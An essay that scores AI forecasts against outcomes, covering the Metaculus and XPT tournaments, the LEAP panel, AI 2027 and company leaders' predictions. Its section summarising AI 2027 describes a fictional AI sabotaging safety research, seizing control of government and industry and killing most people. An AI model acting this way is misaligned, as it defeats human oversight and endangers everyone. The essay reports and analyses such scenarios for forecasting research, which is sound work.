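Open Philanthropy commissioned the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament in 2019, with questions about outcomes six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto tested the combined forecast for bias by recording where each outcome fell in the predicted range. If a forecast is unbiased, half the outcomes should be above its median, a tenth in its top tenth, and so on.

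The 69 outcomes together fitted this pattern, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. AI did better on benchmarks than forecasters expected, while computing hardware improved less and researchers posted fewer papers. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly below the forecasts, but the difference could be due to chance.

Prieto suggests that AI may have been advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its importance outside the laboratory lagged behind, but sees problems with this interpretation. Some of the hardware questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations rather than train AI. The number of papers posted in six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after.

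The forecasts were only slightly better than guesswork. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions about quantities, on a scale where spreading probability evenly over every allowed answer scores 0. Either the AI questions were harder or the prizes didn't attract enough effort. When forecasters were too optimistic, they were usually far too optimistic. The true value was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of their forecasts than between the 10th percentile and the median, although a well-calibrated forecast would put four times as many outcomes in the second range.

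In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predict the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
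| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until about 2025. AI fell short on only one measure, resistance to deliberately altered images, which is a kind of reliability.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, reported results for the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the probability each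 group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But all four resulted from the same improvement in language models, so the true ratio may be closer to four to one.

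The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Experts may simply tend to expect fast progress in their own fields.

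Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple trend extrapolation, but they easily beat a sample of the educated public, whose accuracy would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants.

The organisers also wanted to know whether short-run accuracy could show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Forecasters' accuracy about 2022–2025 gave no reason to favour either figure, because its correlations with their forecasts of long-run risk were all close to zero.

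Neither side's record in this tournament therefore settles the argument about 2100, even though the AI experts were less wrong about benchmarks. The superforecasters' reputation doesn't settle it either. But the result does not prove that the two skills are unrelated, because 38 questions measure a person's skill imprecisely, which pushes any correlation towards zero, and many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. The next group of questions comes due in 2030.

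### Tournaments with AI entrants

AI systems now compete in forecasting tournaments, which tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. In September 2026 an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems matched superforecasters on a regularly updated set of questions.

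Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a more controlled contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the individual ranking, four of the professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

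The prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. If the bots keep improving even slowly, it will probably fail within a year or two. If chance limits how accurate forecasts can be, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose, we would instead see a long run of near-ties.

### How the LEAP panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to track how opinions change, since people in a single tournament forecast only once. It plans to continue the panel until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Narayanan co-wrote, lists 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About a quarter of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the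 public also take part.

The panel answers a new set of questions, called a wave, roughly every month. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, members give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. They also explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey.

These answers let the researchers separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. In the first three waves, each accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts, so the median alone leaves out a lot. For example, the top quarter of experts expected most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 to come from AI-discovered drugs, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%.

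Although forecasters disagree, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and few of these differences were statistically significant. This is surprising, since people often describe economists as sceptics and AI companies' employees as enthusiasts.

### The dispute over three scenarios

LEAP's most quoted result was wrong as first published. The paper reported that the average expert gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance and "slow" progress a 28% chance. But the organisers had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of LEAP's members would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was.

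Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, explained why a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario would answer "30%" whether they were 99% sure of that forecast or only 51% sure. Bouchard compared the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a particular volcano has erupted. Almost all of them will agree by then on whether it has, so someone who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not might answer 100%.

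A forecaster could answer with an average over all the possible votes. That average would equal the probability of rapid progress only if everyone on the panel were sure to recognise it and agree. The members probably won't all agree, since they already disagree about what AI can do.

Connacher Murphy, one of the paper's authors, defended the format, saying it lets the institute reward accurate answers even when no measurement can settle a question. Murphy accepted that the report should have said "best matching". By 2 December 2025, the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

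Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can plan and book a week's family holiday. Respondents couldn't choose a scenario in which AI stagnated, and Bouchard thought this might bias them towards expecting more progress. Murphy replied that some members believed AI had already reached the slow scenario.

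Later events have made the choice harder, because AI has advanced unevenly. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but it now does so more often in mathematics. The same scenario also includes household robots that make coffee and unload dishwashers, but in late 2025 Metaculus users did not expect robots that could do various household chores until 2032. Members who vote in 2030 will have to decide how much weight to give each ability.

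The institute's summaries led to another dispute in February 2026. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, the company that recruits superforecasters, objected to a blog post about when AI would overtake them, saying that the post differed greatly from the full report.

### What the panel expected in 2026

In Wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will affect society by 2040, on Nate Silver's ten-level scale. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who thought AI was most likely to reach the level of electricity rose from 38% to 53%.

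These changes are small given nine months of rapid progress. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, but 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

Under the panel's demanding definition of AGI, the median arrival date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Once the 20% chance that it doesn't is included, the experts' answers imply a 50% chance of AGI by the late 2050s and a 20% chance by 2039.

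The panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. The longest reported horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was already close to both forecasts with almost eight months of the year left.

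The forecasts were very close to METR's old trend. If the horizon doubled every 207 days, as it had from 2019 to early 2025, it would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.5 hours by the end of the year. If it doubled every four months, it would exceed six hours. The panel seems to have expected progress to return to its earlier pace, or to have given little weight to the recent acceleration.

The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, which is harder to reconcile with their forecast for 2026. Together, the two medians imply that the horizon would double about every seven months until December 2026 and then only about every three years. Some experts may have expected a slowdown or doubted that METR would be able to measure such long tasks. Others may have answered the two questions separately, without checking that their answers fit together. The superforecasters' date of 2028 is more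 consistent with their own forecast for 2026.

### Later waves

The next waves asked how the world would differ under the slow and rapid scenarios. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best people at intellectual and physical tasks by 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, from June and July 2026. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects:

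- advanced economies to grow 5% a year in 2050, up from about 2% over the past two decades
- tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050, compared with 1.65 million if progress is slow
- American life expectancy to reach 95 in 2100, compared with 85 if progress is slow.

Forecasters expected life satisfaction to hardly change in either scenario.

The typical expert expects that twenty years after AI surpasses the best humans at almost everything, the economy will grow at only a fraction of the 20–30% a year that Cotra required for transformative AI. The experts gave growth of 10% or more only a one-in-ten chance. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they evidently see large obstacles to turning AI's abilities into economic output. Kokotajlo and his colleagues would say that the experts had not thought through what such capable AI could do.

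The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes Wave 9, conducted in May and June 2026, which covered the dangers of AI. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an event caused by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

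Forecasts of such rare events depend heavily on how the organisers ask for them. Bouchard cites an earlier study by the institute in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they gave a percentage, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. The comparison between slow and rapid progress is probably more reliable than the figure for either scenario alone, since the same people answered both questions in the same format.

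Wave 9 also shows that a forecast's score can depend heavily on the resolution criteria. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because the models were already on the market, so anyone who had expected a government to intervene soon was right but received no credit.

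### LEAP forecasts and results so far

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts with results in October 2026. The table combines Todd's figures with LEAP's reports, including the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

| Measure | Typical forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 75% by 2030 (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
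| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by 2030 (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Work assisted by generative AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

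The largest error was on FrontierMath, whose problems resemble those a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days solving. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and AI passed that level about four years before then.

The result on LiveCodeBench Pro is less certain than it looks, because the hard set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's report pointed out. At the time of the survey, the best models had each solved one of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five. That score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Todd gives the best score by the end of 2025 as 53%, or eight problems. The organisers also count the best score of any model, so luck is more likely to raise the result than to lower it. But forecasters knew this rule, and their forecast for 2030 was still out of date within weeks.

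A low starting figure misled forecasters about work hours. The organisers, citing a study, told them that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours, so most expected the share to double by the end of 2025. The study's estimate for November 2024 was later revised to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from a comparable measurement, the share grew by about 40% from that midpoint. The panel underestimated how much people were using AI but overestimated how fast that use was growing.

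The superforecasters' revenue forecast was more straightforwardly too low, so their underestimates were not confined to benchmarks. Todd erred in the other direction on revenue, with a median of $225 billion by the end of 2026, and expected this to be the one forecast that might prove too high. Of Todd's five LEAP forecasts, three were on course to fall within the stated range, and AI had far exceeded the other two.

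Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also expected low benchmark scores to rise by equal amounts, so that a rise from 2% to 4% implied a later rise from 10% to 12%. On many benchmarks, steady progress multiplies low scores, so the next step from 10% is closer to 20%.

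This comparison, like any made before the deadlines have passed, exaggerates how often forecasters were too cautious, because several forecasts that may prove too high have not come due yet. For example, the median expert expects driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by then, and 15% of adults to use AI for companionship every day. Both forecasts will prove too high if adoption stalls. This bias can't explain the result on FrontierMath, where AI had already scored 40% by the end of 2025. Todd had forecast 32% for a year later, and most of the panel expected less.

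### How forecasters missed the progress in mathematics

Mathematics provides the clearest test because several groups forecast the same kind of achievement shortly before it happened. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey.

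In August and September 2025, LEAP asked a slightly easier question, which also counted cases in which AI "substantially" helped people find a solution. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, which implies a median around 2038. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter of them giving at least 81% and another quarter giving 30% or less.

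One year later, an OpenAI system solved one. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 8 September 2026) concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly must continue to do so. The system proved that it need not, by showing that a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can create a vortex that shrinks and speeds up until its velocity becomes infinite in finite time, although the total energy stays finite.

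OpenAI's researchers had some groups of AI agents try to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. They also set some easier problems, and about 100 agents solved one of these, on a fluid without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the new result and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

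The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone in the history of mathematics and stressed that mathematicians and AI models had worked together. Although people chose the problems and directed the effort, the work clearly meets the wording of LEAP's question, which allowed for human help.

The median researcher's date in the 2024 survey was 28 years too late, and LEAP's implied median was about 12 years too late. The LEAP experts had more evidence, since AI had reached gold level at the Olympiad a few weeks before they answered. Even so, their 10% for 2027 was barely above the chance implied by the historical record. Only one of these problems was solved in 25 years, and at that rate there was about a 9% chance that somebody would solve another between September 2025 and the end of 2027.

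In their written explanations, experts who gave low probabilities argued that an Olympiad problem takes a gifted student an afternoon and needs only known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can occupy a whole career. Many thought that current AI systems lacked the creativity for such work and that developers would need a new kind of architecture. Todd, who gave a 7% chance by December 2027, had also expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas. OpenAI's system progressed from one to the other much sooner than they expected.

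Experts who gave high probabilities pointed out that mathematicians can check proofs, which makes mathematics easier for AI to learn than most subjects. Some named Navier–Stokes as a likely candidate. Many also relied on the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving a Millennium problem with a team of mathematicians and might need a year or a year and a half. A different company produced the solution only about two months after that period ended. Sceptics had tended to dismiss such statements as corporate publicity. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

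Some of the low forecasts may have been more reasonable than they look. The prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award, and many sceptics argued that this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible whatever AI achieved. If LEAP waits for the prize committee, the question for 2027 will resolve as "no", and the people who gave it the lowest probability will get the best score. OpenAI has also said it does not intend to claim the prize. But the rules don't make the forecasts in the 2024 survey more reasonable, because those researchers were forecasting what AI would be able to do.

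Almost nobody publicly forecast the progress correctly. According to Todd, one of the few who did was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who made his forecast in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called it "pure fantasy". Marcus was as wrong as the median researcher and sounded far more certain. Even the cautious LEAP experts had given a 10% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027.

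## AI 2027 and the predictions of company leaders and sceptics

Tournament forecasters give probabilities for separate events. *AI 2027* tells a connected story with dates, while company leaders and their critics mostly make one-line predictions in interviews and blog posts. Both are harder to score than tournament forecasts, but enough of the deadlines have passed to compare the forecasters' records.

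### What happens in AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on building AI to speed up AI research. In 2025 its agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they help OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call this a progress multiplier of 1.5, meaning that a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which they think account for about half of AI progress, with more computation accounting for the rest.

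Each new model then raises the multiplier. It reaches 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March, when OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any human. The company runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times normal speed. They only quadruple the pace of research because experiments still take time to run, and the copies are not yet good at deciding which experiments to run. OpenBrain then trains its AI to choose experiments well, and it has superintelligence by the end of the year.

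Chinese spies steal one of the models in February 2027, which leaves OpenBrain only a few months ahead. When the company's staff find signs that the newest AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing, AI gradually takes control of government and industry, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company pauses for a few months, switches to a safer design and gets lucky. Lifland said in a 2026 podcast interview (AXRP, *50*) that the team had tried to write a good ending that relied less on luck, but couldn't make one realistic.

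He also explained that the team wrote what it thought most likely on the main points, such as the timing and the government's involvement, and then added many details that it knew were individually unlikely. The dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing in early 2024. His median had moved to 2028 by the time they published, but shifting the story by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting. In the original footnotes, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the dates as "something like our mode", meaning the most likely year. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so the final stage might take ten weeks or five years.

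Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends. Its distinctive claim, that automated research will make progress explode, concerns 2027. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that the scenario is two stories, and that the first being accurate doesn't mean the second will be. This caution applies to all the gradings below, because Narayanan and Kapoor expected much the same from 2025 and 2026.

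### How the authors graded it

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated how fast real events were moving compared with the AI 2027 scenario. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are happening half as fast. For example, the leading company in the scenario is worth $500 billion in June 2025, a little over two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so the pace on this measure was roughly 0.4.

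They calculated a pace for each of 15 numerical predictions and averaged them within categories, then across categories. The result was between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average, and they summarised it as 65%. Without the categories, the mean of the 15 predictions would have been 75% and the median 84%. They rejected this method because seven of the 15 concerned computation, which they consider less informative than what AI can do. The choice is reasonable, but it lowered the headline figure by at least ten percentage points.

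| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The miss on SWE-bench was large, given that the best score had been 72% when the forecast began. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated the score, predicting 88% for the end of 2025 when the result was 81%. They underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, so *AI 2027* was more accurate than they were on revenue.

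The grade for AI 2027's forecast of METR's time horizon depends on which version of the forecast one uses. The scenario was published with a graph of AI's 80% horizon, but the team's model had not produced the curve it showed. The real horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, and at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. The team corrected the graph in December 2025. Because the original graph showed a more aggressive forecast than the model supported, 0.66 is the fairer grade for what the team told the public.

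The worst figure was for the scenario's most important variable, how much AI speeds up AI research. Second Thoughts pointed out that this had grown at only 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in April 2025. By their new estimates, it grew during 2025 to about the level they had originally assumed for April. They were therefore wrong mainly about the starting point, although a lower starting point still delays the later stages of the scenario.

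Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were accurate. Personal-assistant agents appeared and struggled to find users, while coding agents changed how programmers worked. But some of the descriptions were easy to get right. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* notes that one long passage, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when the scenario came out. It also lists a possible miss. In the scenario, incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024 no longer occur, but in 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

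The scenario's explosive year starts 21 months after publication and ends after 33 months. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, these would become 32 and 51 months, so this period would run from December 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected the growth of computation and research staff to slow.

In July 2026 they added a note that the pace was more like 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. Some of this increase may come from changes in method. The August grading left out the old benchmark and computation predictions for 2025, including SWE-bench, and scored public and internal estimates of the research speed-up separately. But revenue did accelerate. Todd notes that the leading company in the scenario earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about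 $65 billion.

The scenario's account of mid-2026, titled "China Wakes Up", was mostly wrong. In it, the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI companies and sends most new chips to one enormous site. Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of this, though they thought the scenario was about right that Chinese models would be six months behind. American companies also had weaker security than the scenario assumed. The largest numerical error was in how much the American public thinks about AI. This had not increased at all in the survey Lifland and colleagues had chosen, but they suspected the survey was a poor measure. A reader replied that people who work on AI mostly meet others who are interested in it, so the survey deserved more trust than the authors' impressions.

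### What outsiders found

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an early check, was more favourable. It found that everything predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and described the scenario as only a month behind. But five months of predicted progress had taken six, a pace of 83%, which is within the 70–90% range reported a year later. The two gradings are therefore closer than "one month behind" and "75%" suggest.

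FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) comes from the most doubtful group of forecasters who contributed to the original timeline forecast. In April 2025 they expected superhuman coders in 2032, because they thought research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention would slow progress. A year later, they found many specific parallels between the scenario and real events "scarily close". In the scenario, OpenBrain's model becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code, and the company later withholds a successor from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, an ability that had emerged from general improvements in coding. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to the model. OpenBrain first withholds a model in January 2027, about nine months later than Anthropic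 did.

Other parallels are looser. In the scenario, the US defence department expands its work with the leading company. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but in February 2026 the defence secretary declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the department's terms. A judge later blocked the decision. FutureSearch compares the dispute to the scenario's sidelining of "AI safety sympathizers" inside OpenBrain. A long, detailed story offers many chances to find a resemblance afterwards, and FutureSearch acknowledges that it couldn't measure how many details were right. It also notes that China had been almost absent. Despite the parallels, it moved its own forecast date by only a year, from 2032 to 2031.

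### How the authors' dates moved

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035, partly because of corrections to their model. They used a strict definition, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their forecasts for the Automated Coder, the first milestone in their model, then moved earlier through 2026:

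| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | New model; slower progress than expected in 2025 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizon; more useful coding agents |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New estimates based on coding uplift and revenue |

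Lifland and colleagues described the August change as small. In November they made a much larger one because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. They now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

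They calculated that AI was now speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which would put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, the same variable had been the furthest behind. Both the speed-up and the lead are uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the speed-up from all causes were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. A value near the bottom of that range would probably erase the lead.

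Newspapers treated the revisions of 2025 as a retreat, and readers might reasonably wonder about people who move a date back by years and then forward again. In principle, though, a good forecaster's dates should move in both directions. If Kokotajlo could tell in advance that his next revision would be earlier, he should have made it already. There is also a way to check whether a forecaster moves too much. Take the chance that a forecaster gives to one event by a fixed date, square each change in it until the outcome is known, and add up the squares. For someone who uses evidence well, the total should on average equal

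*p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the first probability. Suppose a forecaster gave AGI by the end of 2028 a 50% chance, then 35%, 45% and 70%, which are invented figures that roughly resemble Kokotajlo's moves. The squares add up to 0.095, well below the 0.25 expected by the time the question is settled. Swings of this size are therefore not excessive in themselves.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have also been steadier over the longer term than the headlines suggest. According to the AI Futures Project, his median was 2070 in 2018, but it has stayed between 2027 and 2030 since November 2020. Someone who always predicted "ten years away" would have moved from 2030 to 2036 over the same period. Lifland's forecast has moved much more, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025.

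The reasons for some of the changes are less reassuring. The July 2025 change came from correcting errors in the authors' own model, not from new facts about AI, and it pushed the model's median back by a year and a half. Lifland had suspected such errors. The model's output for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he had chosen 2030 to allow for whatever the model had left out. The November revision revealed a different problem. Less than three months earlier, all of the authors' model forecasts had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by then below 4%. If METR is right, the model's range was far too narrow, and someone who had given that outcome a 20% chance would deserve at least five times as much credit for it.

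Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagree by more than two years about when the Automated Coder will arrive, although they use the same model and have the same evidence. When a reader asked about this in August, Lifland agreed that the gap was somewhat concerning. Their forecasts will also be hard to score because, since August, they have assumed that developers go as fast as is technically possible. If a government slowed AI down and the dates passed, the forecasts would be neither right nor wrong.

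### Two earlier forecasts

Kokotajlo had written a similar story once before. His 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* describes each year from 2022 to 2026, and *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded the predictions for the first three:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

That makes 19 of 35 correct, which is close to the success rate of the better forecasts from the 1960s. But Kokotajlo's predictions were unusually specific. More than a year before ChatGPT, he described models that reason step by step in words, developers who use more computation on each answer, training runs costing $100 million and American restrictions on AI chip exports. The proportion of correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year of a story builds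 on the last.

Some of his errors came from expecting progress to be slower than it was. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the chip restrictions he predicted for mid-2024 came in late 2022, and that AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, when he had predicted 2025. His most important social prediction, a flood of AI-generated propaganda, was wrong. Critics sometimes count this error against *AI 2027* as well, but Kokotajlo points out that it contains no such prediction for the period so far.

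*Situational Awareness*, a long essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, made a similar forecast in June 2024, almost a year before *AI 2027*. It called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", using AGI to mean models that can do the work of an AI researcher. A scorecard from the essay's second anniversary lists three of its eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, and four as open because their deadlines had not passed.

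The essay's best predictions concerned the inputs to AI development. Aschenbrenner expected computation and algorithms each to contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, which together multiply effective compute by ten. Nathan Delisle audited the arithmetic in June 2025 and found it roughly right, with individual models within a factor of about three of the trend. The predicted tenfold yearly growth is also close to the 10.7-fold growth that Epoch AI's data show for 2020–2025. Spending on data centres grew even faster than the essay had suggested. Revenue was behind its rough projection of $100 billion a year when Jamie Harris checked in March 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that level in July.

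The essay was wrong about freely downloadable models. Aschenbrenner expected them to fade because companies would guard their best algorithms, giving the United States a lasting advantage. Two years later, the best Chinese open models were only months behind. His defenders correctly reply that the most capable models are still proprietary, but his case for treating AI secrets like state secrets depends on the lead lasting. He also predicted that the US government would start a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and it had not done so by mid-2026. This prediction and *AI 2027*'s errors about China both concern government decisions, for which neither forecast had a trend to extrapolate.

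### Company leaders

Company leaders have made some of the boldest short-term predictions. Much of the argument about them depends on the exact words.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | "in three to six months, where AI is writing 90% of the code" | September 2025 | Missed in general; disputed for Anthropic |
| The same | In 12 months AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Missed |
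| Amodei, January 2026 | AI might do "most, maybe all of what software engineers do end-to-end" in 6 to 12 months | January 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Disputed |
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |

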